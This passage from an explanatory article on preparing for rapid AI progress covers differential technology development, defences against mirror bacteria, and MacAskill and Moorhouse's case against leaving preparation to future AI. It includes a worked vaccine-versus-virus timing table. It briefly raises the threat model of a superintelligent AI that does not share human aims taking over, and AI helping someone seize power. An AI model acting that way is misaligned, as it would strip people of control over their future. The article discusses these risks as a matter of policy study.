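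Another suggestion is to speed up some AI progress now. If researchers found more of the easy software improvements early, AI would have fewer left to find all at once later, so progress might be less extreme at its fastest. This could give institutions more time to adapt during the fastest period, but that period would also start sooner. If governments are not ready for a hazard, the earlier start could cancel out the benefit.

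### Developing defences first

Governments and funders can prepare defences without everyone's cooperation. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose that they change the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up defences, safety technologies and safer substitutes. Low-emission energy is the paper's main precedent for a substitute. The approach requires people to predict which technologies will matter and to influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

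Post-quantum cryptography is a good example because the new algorithms were ready before the quantum computers they guard against, and no rival government had to agree to them.

Mirror bacteria are harder to defend against. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants to researchers who study how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, or which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Researchers can do this without making anything close to a mirror cell. But the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria pointed out that medicines would not protect forests or oceans. Some defences would also need the same precursors as the hazard. A large industry making mirror-image antibiotics, for example, would protect some patients but also make mirror chemistry cheaper for someone trying to build the bacterium.

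### Leaving the problem to later AI

Some people argue that little of this preparation is necessary because future AI will do it better, a view that MacAskill and Moorhouse set out and then criticise. On this view, if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) does not share human aims, it will take over and other preparations will be useless. If it does, it can solve the remaining problems. Supporters conclude that people should concentrate on making AI safe and leave everything else until later.

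MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. If AI will soon search for new drugs much faster than people can, a larger manual search today has limited value. They also think most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait, though a few people should still develop expertise in it. But they identify several kinds of decision that cannot wait:

- **Hazards that arrive early.** AI may help people build a weapon or seize power before it is good enough to help others stop them.
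- **Work with long delays.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject. Political leaders usually serve for years, so the people in charge when a crisis begins may have taken office long before it.
- **Precedents.** Countries are already forming norms on autonomous weapons. The main treaty on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for almost 60 years, so decisions made now could still apply after AI has transformed the world.
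- **Deals that depend on uncertainty.** Before anyone knows who will win a race to superintelligence, rivals may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once there is a winner, it has no such reason to share.

The last of these would also require each side to believe that the winner will keep its promise, which would be hard to ensure. The point about delays has better historical support.

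*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a similar position. It accepts that AI could speed up safety research and help institutions respond. In computer security, attackers and defenders might both work at AI speed. But some defences require more slow physical work than the threats they counter. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccine.

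This matters even if AI helps both sides equally. Suppose someone could build a dangerous virus after 24 months of research, and defenders foresee it and start on a vaccine at the same time. The vaccine needs 12 months of research, then nine months of manufacturing and distribution that AI cannot speed up.

| Case | Virus ready | Vaccine ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 21 months | 3 months early |
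| Research 10x faster | 2.4 months | 10.2 months | Almost 8 months late |
| Research 10x faster, factories and distribution prepared beforehand | 2.4 months | 2.2 months | About 6 days early |

In the last row, preparation has cut the nine months to one. AI designs the vaccine, but the vaccine arrives in time only because people had already built the factories and planned the distribution. A more capable AI system might also find a vaccine that is quicker to make, so the nine months may not be a fixed limit. That would help only if people had the system and used it before someone built the virus.

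People can also influence how soon AI becomes useful to defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting the data that defensive systems will need and making it easier for governments to use advanced AI. In 2025, American and British officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. If research were moving ten times faster, a six-month delay in approving such a model would put defenders behind by the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace.
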